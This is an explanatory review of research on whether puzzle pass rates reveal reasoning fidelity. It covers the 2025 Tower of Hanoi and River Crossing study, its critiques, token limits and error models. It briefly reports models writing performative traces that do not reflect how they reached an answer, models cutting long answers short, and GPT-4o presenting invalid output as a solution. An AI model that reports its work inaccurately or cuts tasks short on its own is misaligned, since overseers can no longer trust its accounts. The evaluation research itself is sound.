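# Can final-answer pass rates on controlled puzzles show how faithfully a model reasons?

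## What can a pass rate, a puzzle and a reasoning trace each tell us?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. The working is the model's reasoning trace, which many papers call its chain of thought or its intermediate tokens. Traces often read like a person thinking on paper, with plans, checks and second thoughts, but they may not record how the model reached its answer. Most evaluations score only the final answer.

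The usual score is the pass rate, the share of attempts whose final answer a checker accepts. If a model tries a puzzle 25 times and the checker accepts 15 answers, the pass rate is 60%. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same problem is correct. When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that is right one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%. Pass@k therefore measures what a model can solve with retries, and a high value doesn't mean that any single attempt is likely to be correct.

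Training often relies on the final answer too. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's final answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, note that the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded correct answers and proper formatting without directly assessing the content of the trace. Such training favours traces that help produce correct answers but doesn't require them to derive those answers correctly, so a high pass rate doesn't show whether they do. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, note more generally that recall, a shortcut and a real step-by-step search can all produce the same answer.

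### Why researchers turned to puzzles

Mathematics competitions were the standard test of reasoning models, but their results were ambiguous. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), the Apple study that prompted much of the later dispute, compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts at equal token budgets. The two kinds of model had similar pass@k on MATH-500, an older problem set. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the gap was wider on the 2025 edition.

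The newer problems may have been harder and rewarded real reasoning, or there may have been less contamination, meaning that fewer of them had leaked into the training data. Human contestants scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which hints at contamination but doesn't prove it. A fixed exam can't settle the question, because nobody can raise the difficulty of its problems while holding everything else constant. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of mathematics benchmarks in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, and built a suite of nine adjustable puzzles in response.

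A controlled puzzle has fixed rules, a size the experimenter can vary, and a program that checks every move. The rules stay the same as the puzzle grows, so a change in the pass rate has fewer possible causes. The checking is exact, so no human or other model has to judge whether an argument sounds right.

Puzzles give only limited protection against contamination. An experimenter can generate many fresh instances of some puzzles, which lowers the risk that a model has seen the particular answer. That risk doesn't fall much for the Tower of Hanoi, because it has essentially one instance per size. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 10,817 puzzles at sizes one to ten, and only 60 of them are Hanoi puzzles, even after the team added permuted variants. Shojaee and colleagues also think it likely that standard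 solution programs for their puzzles are in the models' training data.

### The four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles, and Mannem and colleagues took over the same four.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked in order of size on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the third peg. Each move lifts the top disk off one peg and puts it on another, and no disk may ever rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other n − 1 disks must be moved to the second peg before the largest disk can move to the third, and then they must be moved again to go on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

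**Checker Jumping** uses a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right, and an empty cell in the middle. The two colours must swap sides. A checker can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty cell next to it or by jumping over exactly one checker of the other colour into the empty cell. The minimum is (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Every red checker has to get past every blue one, which takes n² jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2n slides. With four checkers of each colour, the minimum is 24 moves.

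In **River Crossing**, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people and cannot travel empty. On either bank and in the boat, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues set k to 2 for two or three pairs and to 3 for more. Three pairs need 11 crossings. The number of crossings has no formula as simple as those for the other two puzzles, but it grows roughly in proportion to n.

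In **Blocks World**, lettered blocks stand in stacks, and the solver must rearrange them into a given pattern. Only the top block of a stack can move, onto another stack or into an empty position. In the Apple version, the blocks start in two stacks and must end interleaved in one, so the solver has to take both stacks apart completely. The minimum number of moves again grows roughly linearly.

Because of these growth rates, "size 8" means very different amounts of work in different puzzles. Plots of pass rate against n for Hanoi and Blocks World are therefore not on the same scale.

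### Replaying a solution

In the Apple experiments, a model must give its final answer as a list of moves. For Hanoi, each move names a disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to, with the pegs numbered 0, 1 and 2. The checker is a simulator, a small program that tracks every disk's position and plays the list through from the start. At each move, it checks that the peg numbers exist, that the source peg has a disk, that the named disk is on top, and that the disk won't land on a smaller one. If the move passes, the simulator updates the position and goes on to the next. After the last move, it compares the position with the goal.

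When a solution fails, the simulator records the number of the first illegal or wrong move, called the first-failure position. The simulators for the other puzzles work the same way but check different rules. For example, the River Crossing simulator checks the rule about agents in the boat and on each bank after every crossing.

In Utsho and colleagues' formal statement of the standard, a solution is valid if every action is legal in the state produced by the previous actions and the last state is a goal state. Neither condition requires the shortest route, and Shojaee and colleagues did not grade Hanoi answers for length, so a valid solution with unnecessary moves still passes.

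With three disks, the shortest solution runs as follows. Each peg's contents appear from bottom to top.

| Move | Action | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 3 2 1 | | |
| 1 | disk 1, peg 0 to 2 | 3 2 | | 1 |
| 2 | disk 2, peg 0 to 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | disk 1, peg 2 to 1 | 3 | 2 1 | |
| 4 | disk 3, peg 0 to 2 | | 2 1 | 3 |
| 5 | disk 1, peg 1 to 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | disk 2, peg 1 to 2 | 1 | | 3 2 |
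| 7 | disk 1, peg 0 to 2 | | | 3 2 1 |

Suppose a model gives a five-move answer instead: disk 1 to peg 1, disk 2 to peg 1, disk 3 to peg 2, disk 2 to peg 2, disk 1 to peg 2. A grader that checks only the end state accepts it, because all three disks finish on peg 2 in the right order. This grader is close to useless for Hanoi, since the question states the end state and a model could copy it. A grader that replays every move rejects the answer and reports a first-failure position of 2, where disk 2 lands on the smaller disk 1.

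Suppose next that the model returns the correct seven moves, but its trace contains the false claim that disk 3 is on peg 1 after the third move. The replaying grader accepts the answer because it does not read the trace. Only a grader that compares each claim in the trace with the true position finds the mistake.

### A list of moves is not a single number

Studies of these puzzles generally use the replaying grader, so final-answer accuracy is a stricter test here than in mathematics. The answer is itself a sequence of steps, and one bad step makes it wrong. Guessing is also much less likely to succeed. A solver that picks at random among the legal moves finds the seven-move solution above once in 1,458 tries. By contrast, the synthetic arithmetic problems that Puduppully and colleagues studied have whole-number answers from 0 to 22, and a program that always answers zero gets about 15%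 of them right.

Single-answer grading can also miss errors in the working. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to hard physics questions, each with one exact answer. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. The team marked the first false claim in each solution without judging how much it mattered to the result, so some of the 24 errors may be minor. If the models had been required to list every step in a form that a program could replay, solutions with such errors would have been marked wrong.

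Still, the move list is a product of the model's reasoning and doesn't show the reasoning itself. A model could find the seven moves by searching, running the textbook recursion, or remembering them. In the Apple experiments, it could even copy them, since the Hanoi prompt uses this three-disk solution to illustrate the answer format. The grader only replays the moves, so it gives full marks in every case.

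### Rule-following, validity and faithfulness

"Reasoning fidelity" has no settled definition, and people who argue about it often mean different things. For puzzles, it covers three properties that need separate measurements.

Rule-following means making each move legally and from the correct current state. The simulator measures this directly from the answer. Mannem and colleagues score the legality of moves separately from reaching the goal, because a single score can combine different failures. A model that makes forty legal moves and then stops short fails differently from one that breaks a rule on its second move, but both score zero on pass rate.

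Trace validity is a property of the text a model writes before its answer. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when its steps are "locally correct under the rules of a given problem domain" and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Where possible, they want validity checked mechanically, such as by redoing the arithmetic or testing the constraints, rather than judged by how plausible the trace seems.

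The same guide counts a reasoning trace as faithful if it shows what the model actually used to reach its answer. Reading the trace more carefully can't establish this. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that should affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes.

An answer can be right even when the trace is invalid. In one problem from Puduppully and colleagues' paper, the task is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh. Each marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). All arithmetic wraps round at 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16 organs per manatee, and 21 × 16 gives 14 for the marsh. Suppose the trace adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea. The step is invalid, but both numbers are 21, so the answer is still 14. Puduppully and colleagues' checker catches the error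 because it checks which quantities a step uses as well as their values.

In these experiments, 31.6% of correct answers on the hardest problems came with an invalid trace, though the model was small and had been trained from scratch on shorter problems.

A model can also write a valid trace without using it to reach its answer. Suppose a model has memorised the seven moves for three disks, writes out a flawless derivation of them, and then gives the list from memory. Every step would pass a validity check, but the model would have given the same answer without them. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) decoded a model's internal state at each step of its trace to estimate when it had settled on an answer. On one planning question, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 seemed to have settled by step 1, though the written trace continued. The estimate is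 indirect, and an early commitment does not prove that the later steps did not affect the answer, but correct steps alone are not evidence that the model needed them.

A trace can also be faithful but invalid. For example, a model may rely on the wrong position for a disk and state that position in its trace. That trace is more useful for debugging than one with correct steps that the model didn't use.

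How much a trace contributes to the answer seems to depend on difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer from its internal activations well before the text revealed it, and the gap was much larger on easy recall questions than on hard science questions. If puzzles behave the same way, a model's trace may contribute little to its answer with three disks but much more with seven, and the pass rate would not show this difference if the model solved both.

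## What did the 2025 puzzle study find, and which findings survived criticism?

Shojaee and colleagues raised the difficulty of their puzzles step by step and examined the traces as well as the answers, so their results show more than a pass rate alone can. They released the study in June 2025, and a revised version appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The study set off an unusually loud argument. Some readers took the results as proof that reasoning models don't reason, and others dismissed the experiments as badly designed (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*). Most of the measurements have held up for the models in the study. A few were worthless from the start, and researchers still disagree about what the rest mean.

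The main comparisons used two matched pairs of models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without a long reasoning trace. DeepSeek-R1 shares its base with DeepSeek-V3, which answers more directly. A performance gap within a pair is therefore unlikely to come from the base model's size or general knowledge. The team also picked these models because it could read their traces. OpenAI doesn't share the traces of its o-series, so o3-mini appears only in the comparisons of answers and token counts.

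Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens (words, word fragments and symbols) and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. In the NeurIPS version, Shojaee and colleagues added a third pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, and mentioned a filter that kept only answers in the requested format.

### Three regimes and a collapse

On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning model in each pair matched or beat its reasoning counterpart and used fewer tokens. The reasoning model did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both scored close to zero on the largest, so reasoning training moved the failures to larger puzzles without removing them. The same pattern appeared when the team compared pass@k at equal token budgets, which let the non-reasoning model make more attempts.

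The team then tested five reasoning set-ups: o3-mini at two effort settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its trace switched on. The pass rates of all five fell to near zero beyond a certain puzzle size, a pattern called accuracy collapse. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, they mostly collapsed at three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

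Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) criticize the original paper in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* for reporting these averages without confidence intervals. This matters for the three regimes because two models that each succeed half the time can easily have pass rates 25 percentage points apart over 25 attempts by chance, so a modest gap at a single puzzle size means little. The collapse is much less likely to be due to chance, because a model with a true pass rate above about 11% would fail all 25 attempts less than 5% of the time.

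The stranger result was that reasoning models wrote longer traces as the puzzles got harder, but shorter ones once difficulty neared the point of collapse, although most runs had plenty of their token budget left. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a fundamental limit on how reasoning effort scales with difficulty. Several critics think the models were simply giving up on a tedious task.

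### Right and wrong solutions inside the trace

The team prompted the models to write out a complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution in their trace. This let the team extract each distinct list from Claude's traces, note how far into the trace it appeared, and replay it in the simulator.

On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On medium-sized puzzles, it explored wrong solutions first and found the correct one late. On hard puzzles, its reasoning traces contained no correct solutions, and it often stuck with an early wrong one. In the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of the candidate solutions fell or fluctuated as the trace went on with one to four disks, rose slightly with five to seven, and stayed near zero with eight or more.

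The trace analysis shows more than a pass rate does. Claude may solve the puzzle correctly with either two disks or six, but it reaches the answer differently. The analysis covers only one model, and it checks the candidate answers within a trace but not the sentences between them, so it doesn't measure whether the trace is valid. It also doesn't measure faithfulness, since nobody altered a candidate to see whether the final answer changed.

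The team published two abridged traces, which show how much text lies between candidate solutions. In one, Claude solves the two-disk Tower of Hanoi in three moves, then goes over the same solution six more times, partly because of a suspected typo in the question. The analysis discards duplicates, so it counts all seven as one correct candidate.

The other trace is for River Crossing with two pairs. Claude rejects a legal position, claiming that actor 2 is with agent 1 and without agent 2, although agent 2 is on the same bank. Later it misses a real violation at the third crossing, which leaves actor 1 with agent 2 and without agent 1, and declares the solution correct. The prompt's example of the answer format was a valid solution for two pairs, so Claude could have passed by copying it. This attempt counts as a zero in the pass rate. The trace also shows that the model misapplied the puzzle's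 central rule, both by rejecting a legal position and by accepting an illegal one, and more searching would not have fixed that.

### Handing over the algorithm

If a model fails a puzzle because it can't find the method, giving it the method should help. Shojaee and colleagues put pseudocode for the textbook solution to the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

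Critics replied that the models already knew this famous algorithm, so the prompt told them nothing new. That is probably true, but if so, the models knew the procedure and still didn't carry it out to the end. This is the paper's most informative result about rule-following because it separates knowing a method from executing it.

To answer the critics, the team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle with shorter solutions, and again saw no meaningful improvement. This result doesn't show that the model can't execute prescribed steps. The Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, but the Checker Jumping pseudocode is a backtracking search that tries the possible slides and jumps from each position and backs out when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to explore dead ends and keep track of where it has been, so it would be surprising if the pseudocode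 helped much.

### Where the first error comes

Some of the paper's most quoted numbers come from the simulator's record of where each solution first went wrong. In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first error. With twelve disks, it sometimes failed before move 50. In River Crossing with three pairs, it went wrong at about the fourth of 11 crossings.

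Shojaee and colleagues argue that a model that really understands the Hanoi procedure should not fail earlier on a larger puzzle than on a smaller one. That inference depends on how often this happened. A model with the same small chance of error at every move would also fail at move 50 in some runs and at move 100 in others, whatever the number of disks. Ruling this out would require the distribution of failure positions at each size, but the paper's appendix pools all sizes of a puzzle together. The pooled distributions show that reasoning models got further on average than their non-reasoning counterparts, with more variation. At the largest sizes, the non-reasoning models occasionally got further.

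The contrast between puzzles is harder to attribute to chance. Claude could make 31 correct moves in one puzzle but could not make 11 in another. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models therefore saw few examples in training. In the revised version, they add that the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model, and that they mean puzzle size mainly as a way to track behaviour within a single puzzle.

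### The puzzles that had no solution

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing and would have listed it as first author if the preprint server's rules had allowed it. He had not expected people to take the comment at face value. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces his explanation that he had intended "obvious satire", and The Decoder reported that he called it a joke filled with errors. Some of the reply's arguments are poor, but the one most damaging to the study is correct.

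That argument concerns River Crossing. With a boat for three people, the puzzle can be solved for up to five pairs but not for six or more. With a boat for four, it can be solved for any number of pairs. Shojaee and colleagues kept the boat at three for all the larger puzzles, so every instance with six or more pairs was impossible. The models could only score zero on these instances, and the original paper counted them as failures.

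A short program would have caught the mistake. The twelve people and the boat can each be on either of two banks, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, and a computer can search all of them in well under a second. A simulator that checks moves isn't enough, because it can reject every wrong answer without showing that the puzzle has no solution.

Lawsen also says that the models got zeros for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but there is reason to doubt this. When Khan and colleagues gave River Crossing to OpenAI's o4-mini without tools, the model repeatedly declared solvable versions "logically impossible". If a model calls solvable puzzles impossible too, then calling an unsolvable one impossible isn't good evidence of insight. An evaluator would have to compare how often the model calls each kind of puzzle impossible.

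In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues drop the puzzles with six or more pairs. They understate the problem, writing that the need for a larger boat alters the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning. They also argue that their conclusion is unaffected because most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists. This is fair for those models, but it doesn't extend to reasoning models in general, since Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the solvable puzzles that use a two-person boat.

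### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen's other main objection is that the answers become too long to write out. A Hanoi answer roughly doubles in length with each added disk, so a model that can write only 64,000 tokens eventually can't fit it. Lawsen checked with OpenAI's tokenizer and used 10 tokens per move, so an answer for n disks takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
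|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

With 13 or more disks, no model could have passed, however well it reasoned, because the answer exceeds the token limit. Twelve disks is a borderline case. The answer fits, but the prompt also asked for complete move lists in the trace, and one full draft plus the final answer would take about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. At eight disks, the collapse was already well under way, even though the limit leaves room to write the whole solution 25 times.

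The first version of Lawsen's comment assumed that a model had to write out the complete list of moves again at every step of its trace. The number of tokens then grows with the square of the number of moves, which puts the limit at six or seven disks, very close to where the models actually collapsed. Readers pointed out that models usually go straight to the final list instead. Lawsen's text had also given 5 tokens per move while the formulas used 10. He corrected both points, and the corrected limit is 12 or 13 disks. He acknowledges that most models collapsed well before that.

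Khan and colleagues make a similar calculation with 8 tokens per move and also find a limit of about 13 disks. They wrongly write that this limit corresponds to the failures in the Apple study. The two differ by about five disks, which is a factor of 32 in the number of moves.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi results above 12 disks. For the remaining sizes, they point to where the first error occurred, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that makes an illegal move 400 tokens into its answer has not reached its token limit.

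### Did they stop early by choice?

After the correction, Lawsen argued instead that a model might cut its answer short even when it has enough room to finish. Lawsen quotes a replication on Twitter in which a model wrote out part of a Hanoi solution, said the pattern continued, and stopped to avoid making the answer too long. On this view, using fewer tokens near the collapse is a sensible response to a boring request. Khan and colleagues compare this behavior to that of a person who is asked to plan thousands of moves in their head and doesn't bother.

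The blogger Goedecke (2025) makes a similar argument in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*. Dubach, in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, quotes his observation that models "decide early on that hundreds of algorithmic steps are too many" and don't start. Goedecke concludes that eight disks and ten disks are different tests, because the model works through the algorithm with eight but looks for a way to avoid it with ten. If he is right, adding disks changes the task as well as its difficulty, which undermines the main reason for using controlled puzzles.

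The first-failure positions show that early stopping can't account for all the failures. If a model simply stops, the moves it has written up to then can all be legal, but an illegal move at position 40 is a mistake, whatever the model thought about the length of the task. However, the reply from Shojaee and colleagues gives only typical positions, and doesn't count how many answers broke a rule and how many ended too soon. The format filter in the NeurIPS version may have removed some of the refusals, though the paper's main text doesn't give a number. A breakdown by failure type, which the simulator already recorded, would have largely settled how many failures were due to early stopping.

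### Taking chance out of the sampling

Language models normally pick each token at random, weighted by its probability. Some critics suggested that a long answer fails only because one of its thousands of picks is unlucky. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token.

R1 still collapsed at temperature zero, and on smaller puzzles than with normal sampling. On the Tower of Hanoi, it failed from eight disks up at temperature zero. With normal sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk attempts and collapsed at nine disks. In Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero, but with sampling it scored 44.1% at four blocks and did not collapse until 30 blocks. The team concludes that random sampling is not the main cause of the collapse and even helps a little.

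The test is weak, though. It uses one Hanoi puzzle per size and no random sampling, so R1 gives nearly the same answer every time, and 25 runs provide little more evidence than one. R1's drop from 44.1% to a collapse on four blocks may have occurred because its most probable answer happened to be wrong. The Blocks World figures also don't fit the team's summary that the collapse comes at roughly the same points in all the puzzles.

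Even without random draws, a model's most probable next move can be wrong, and a longer solution gives the model more chances to make a mistake. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains the Hanoi collapse this way. In its experiment, models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk solution, with the disk labels shuffled so that a memorised answer would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched what a build-up of small random errors would produce. The paper confirms the collapse but disputes what it shows about reasoning.

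### The Tower of Hanoi in short stretches

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length objection more directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi with three to ten disks and asked for only a fixed number of moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the previous moves had reached. Each answer was short, so the model had no need to abbreviate and would not hit the token limit. They ran ten trials for each number of disks.

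The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Its total token use also fell there, but partly because a run ends at the first error, so an early error leaves a low total. The average number of tokens per request is a better measure, and it also fell once the puzzles were too hard for the model to solve.

This is good evidence that the length of a single answer doesn't explain the collapse, but ten trials is a small sample, and the comparison with Apple's models relies on values the team read off published graphs. The short stretches also leave the total number of moves unchanged, so an eight-disk run still needs 255 correct moves. They change the task slightly too, because at every restart the model has to work out the next move from a half-finished position instead of continuing a sequence it had begun.

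In a second experiment, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. The pair did worse, and struggled with four or more disks. In most trials, the copies made no illegal moves but kept undoing and redoing the same steps. Their token use stayed high, and these runs scored zero.

### Is writing a program the same as solving the puzzle?

Lawsen also asked models for a program instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 had to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer, and takes this as proof that the models' reasoning was intact. He gives no pass rates, and says he couldn't afford enough trials for a sound statistical sample.

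The experiment shows that the models knew the procedure, but even with more trials it wouldn't show that they could follow it, which is what the move list tests. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is the same few lines for 3 disks as for 15, so the 15-disk version is no harder to write. It is also a standard textbook exercise, which a model could reproduce from memory. The computer that runs the program makes all 32,767 moves, so the model never has to keep track of the disks.

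Khan and colleagues make a broader objection. They argue that the Apple study measured the lack of tools, because the models had to write out thousands of steps when they would normally have written code. In their trials with River Crossing, o4-mini failed every nontrivial version without tools. With a Python interpreter, o4-mini and GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, solved puzzles with up to five pairs, usually by writing an exhaustive search.

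They then moved to 20 pairs and a boat for four, where exhaustive search is too slow. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a plausible but faulty rule and presented its invalid output as a solution. o4-mini also began with a faulty method, but it simulated the result, noticed the failure, and switched to one that worked. A handful of recorded conversations is weak evidence of how often either model succeeds, but these show that a model with tools still has to reason about which method to use and check that it works.

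Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model without its tools, when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. That is a good question for people who want to know what an AI system can do, but Shojaee and colleagues were asking a different one. They compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether they understand.

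That defence is reasonable, but results from the same puzzles count against their further claim that a model which can't reliably carry out steps by itself can hardly be expected to write complex code. Models that failed to list long sequences of moves wrote working programs to generate them. Executing a procedure and expressing it as code are separate abilities, and evaluators need to specify which one they are scoring.

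### Where each finding stands

The paper's wording softened between versions. The earlier abstract ends by raising "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities", while the NeurIPS abstract raises questions about the nature of their reasoning capabilities. "Surprising limitations" in exact computation became "surprising behaviors", and in several places a collapse to zero became one to near zero. An appendix in the earlier version illustrates the uneven first errors by comparing 15 disks with 8, but the later version compares 12 with 10 because the 15-disk results had been removed. The later abstract still reports a "complete accuracy collapse", and the paper still describes the drop in token use as a "fundamental" limitation.

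Lawsen noticed that the Blocks World prompt asks for the shortest solution, while the checker accepts any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder in general, so a model that followed the prompt literally may have spent effort on something that earned no credit. Shojaee and colleagues don't mention this, or the missing confidence intervals, in their published replies.

*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a response published the week after the paper's release, objects to generalizing from four puzzles to barriers facing reasoning models as a whole. That objection has grown stronger because newer models have since outperformed all those in the study, including on planning problems. The sizes in the table below therefore describe models from the first half of 2025.

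| Finding | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models fail River Crossing with six or more pairs | Withdrawn | The puzzles had no solution |
| Models fail the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks | Withdrawn | The answer doesn't fit in 64,000 tokens |
| Hanoi accuracy collapses from about eight disks | Standing | The limit is far away, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at a similar size in short stretches |
| Models fail River Crossing with three pairs | Standing for most of the models tested | The puzzle is solvable and short, but Gemini 2.5 Pro coped well with two-person boats |
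| Supplying the Hanoi algorithm doesn't help | Standing | Prior knowledge of the algorithm would explain the lack of improvement, but not the failure to execute it |
| Supplying the Checker Jumping algorithm doesn't help | Weakened | The algorithm was a search and did not prescribe the moves |
| Reasoning models lose on easy puzzles, win on middling ones and collapse on hard ones | Weakened | The collapse is clear, but small gaps at 25 attempts may be chance |
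| Correct solutions appear early in easy traces and late in harder ones | Standing, for one model | The analysis covers only Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Claude sometimes fails earlier with 12 disks than with 10 | Disputed | Random slips could produce the same pattern |
| Traces get shorter near the collapse | Standing as a measurement, disputed as a limit on reasoning | The models may have been avoiding a long answer |
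| The collapse reveals a fundamental limit on reasoning | Disputed | Accumulated errors, early stopping and the ban on tools are rival explanations |

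## Does a sudden fall in accuracy mean that reasoning has broken down?

A sudden fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean that reasoning has broken down, because a language model can go from solving most puzzles to solving almost none while its chance of getting any single move wrong stays the same.

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. It then gets all T moves right with probability pᵀ. For the Tower of Hanoi with n disks, T is 2ⁿ − 1.

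| Disks | Moves | Pass rate if p = 0.999 | Pass rate if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the pass rate. Squaring barely changes a number close to 1 but drastically shrinks a small one, so the last column drops sharply when plotted against the number of disks. The model follows the rules equally well in every row, and only the length of the task changes.

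As Sinha, Arun and colleagues show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the same formula implies that the pass rate falls to a given level s at a solution length of ln(s)/ln(p). It falls to 50% at 69 moves when p is 0.99 and at 693 moves when p is 0.999. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows solutions ten times as long at the same pass rate, but on the Tower of Hanoi this adds only three or four disks.

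Some of the Apple results fit this pattern. DeepSeek-R1's pass rate of 18.2% with eight disks implies an error on about 0.7% of moves. The same error rate gives a pass rate of only about 3% with nine disks, where the model collapsed. A model with a true pass rate of 3% would have more than a 40% chance of failing 25 attempts in a row. Two points can't confirm the formula, but a constant error rate could explain this drop.

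### Testing for a constant error rate

Under the simple formula, the chance of failing at a given move is the same in a small puzzle as in a large one. The position of the first failure in each attempt can be used to test this, but raw counts are misleading because fewer attempts reach the later moves. With 1,000 attempts and a constant error rate of 1% per move, about 395 attempts fail within the first 50 moves, 239 within the next 50 and 145 within the 50 after that.

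The right measure is the hazard rate, the number of attempts that fail at move t divided by the number still correct when they reach it. In the example, the same 39.5% of the remaining attempts fail in each block of 50 moves. A typical first-failure position, such as those Shojaee and colleagues quote, isn't enough to calculate the hazard rate because it leaves out how many attempts got that far.

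The Tower of Hanoi can help separate the effect of the number of disks from the effect of solution length. The first 31 moves of the shortest eight-disk solution are the five-disk solution with two of the pegs swapped. If the number of disks has no effect in itself, a model should complete those 31 moves about as often as it solves the five-disk puzzle. If it does much worse, the three extra disks have changed its behaviour before the additional length could matter. If it does equally well but its chance of error per move rises later, the cause is how far it has got into the solution.

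A hazard curve can be hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a model may use a sound method on some attempts and a bad one on others. The bad attempts fail first, so the combined hazard rate starts high and then falls, even if each method has a constant error rate. Second, a model may stop early without breaking a rule. Those attempts should be removed from the hazard calculation at the point where they stop and counted separately, because treating the stop as a wrong move would mix refusals with mistakes.

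The comparison also needs more data than most puzzle studies collect. Even with 200 attempts at each size and a true success rate of 73%, the two shares could differ by about 9 percentage points by chance, so 25 attempts are far too few.

### Errors that build up to a threshold

*A model of errors in transformers* attributes the Hanoi collapse to accumulated error, but it also reports that a constant error rate fits the data poorly. It offers a different formula based on attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token gets when a language model computes the next one. A single Hanoi move depends on only a few earlier tokens. If irrelevant tokens also get some weight, they shift the model's internal result slightly away from the correct one. The model still writes the right token if the shift is small, because the result is still closest to that token, but it writes a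 wrong one once the shift exceeds a threshold.

The model uses the same learned weights at every step, so these errors tend to push in the same direction. Their typical size then grows in proportion to the length of the task, c, whereas independent errors would partly cancel and grow only as √c. The formula treats the largest error in an answer as having q components, each following a bell curve centred on zero. The accuracy is then

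accuracy = P( χ²(q) < q / (r c²) ),

where χ²(q) is the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables. The two fitted numbers are r, a noise rate, and q, which roughly counts the plausible wrong directions. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(r c²)).

In the Hanoi experiment, the prompt gave a rule for every move. The model writes the move's number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counting from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk visits the pegs in a fixed order, so the model doesn't need to search or plan, and a failure to do either can't explain the collapse in accuracy.

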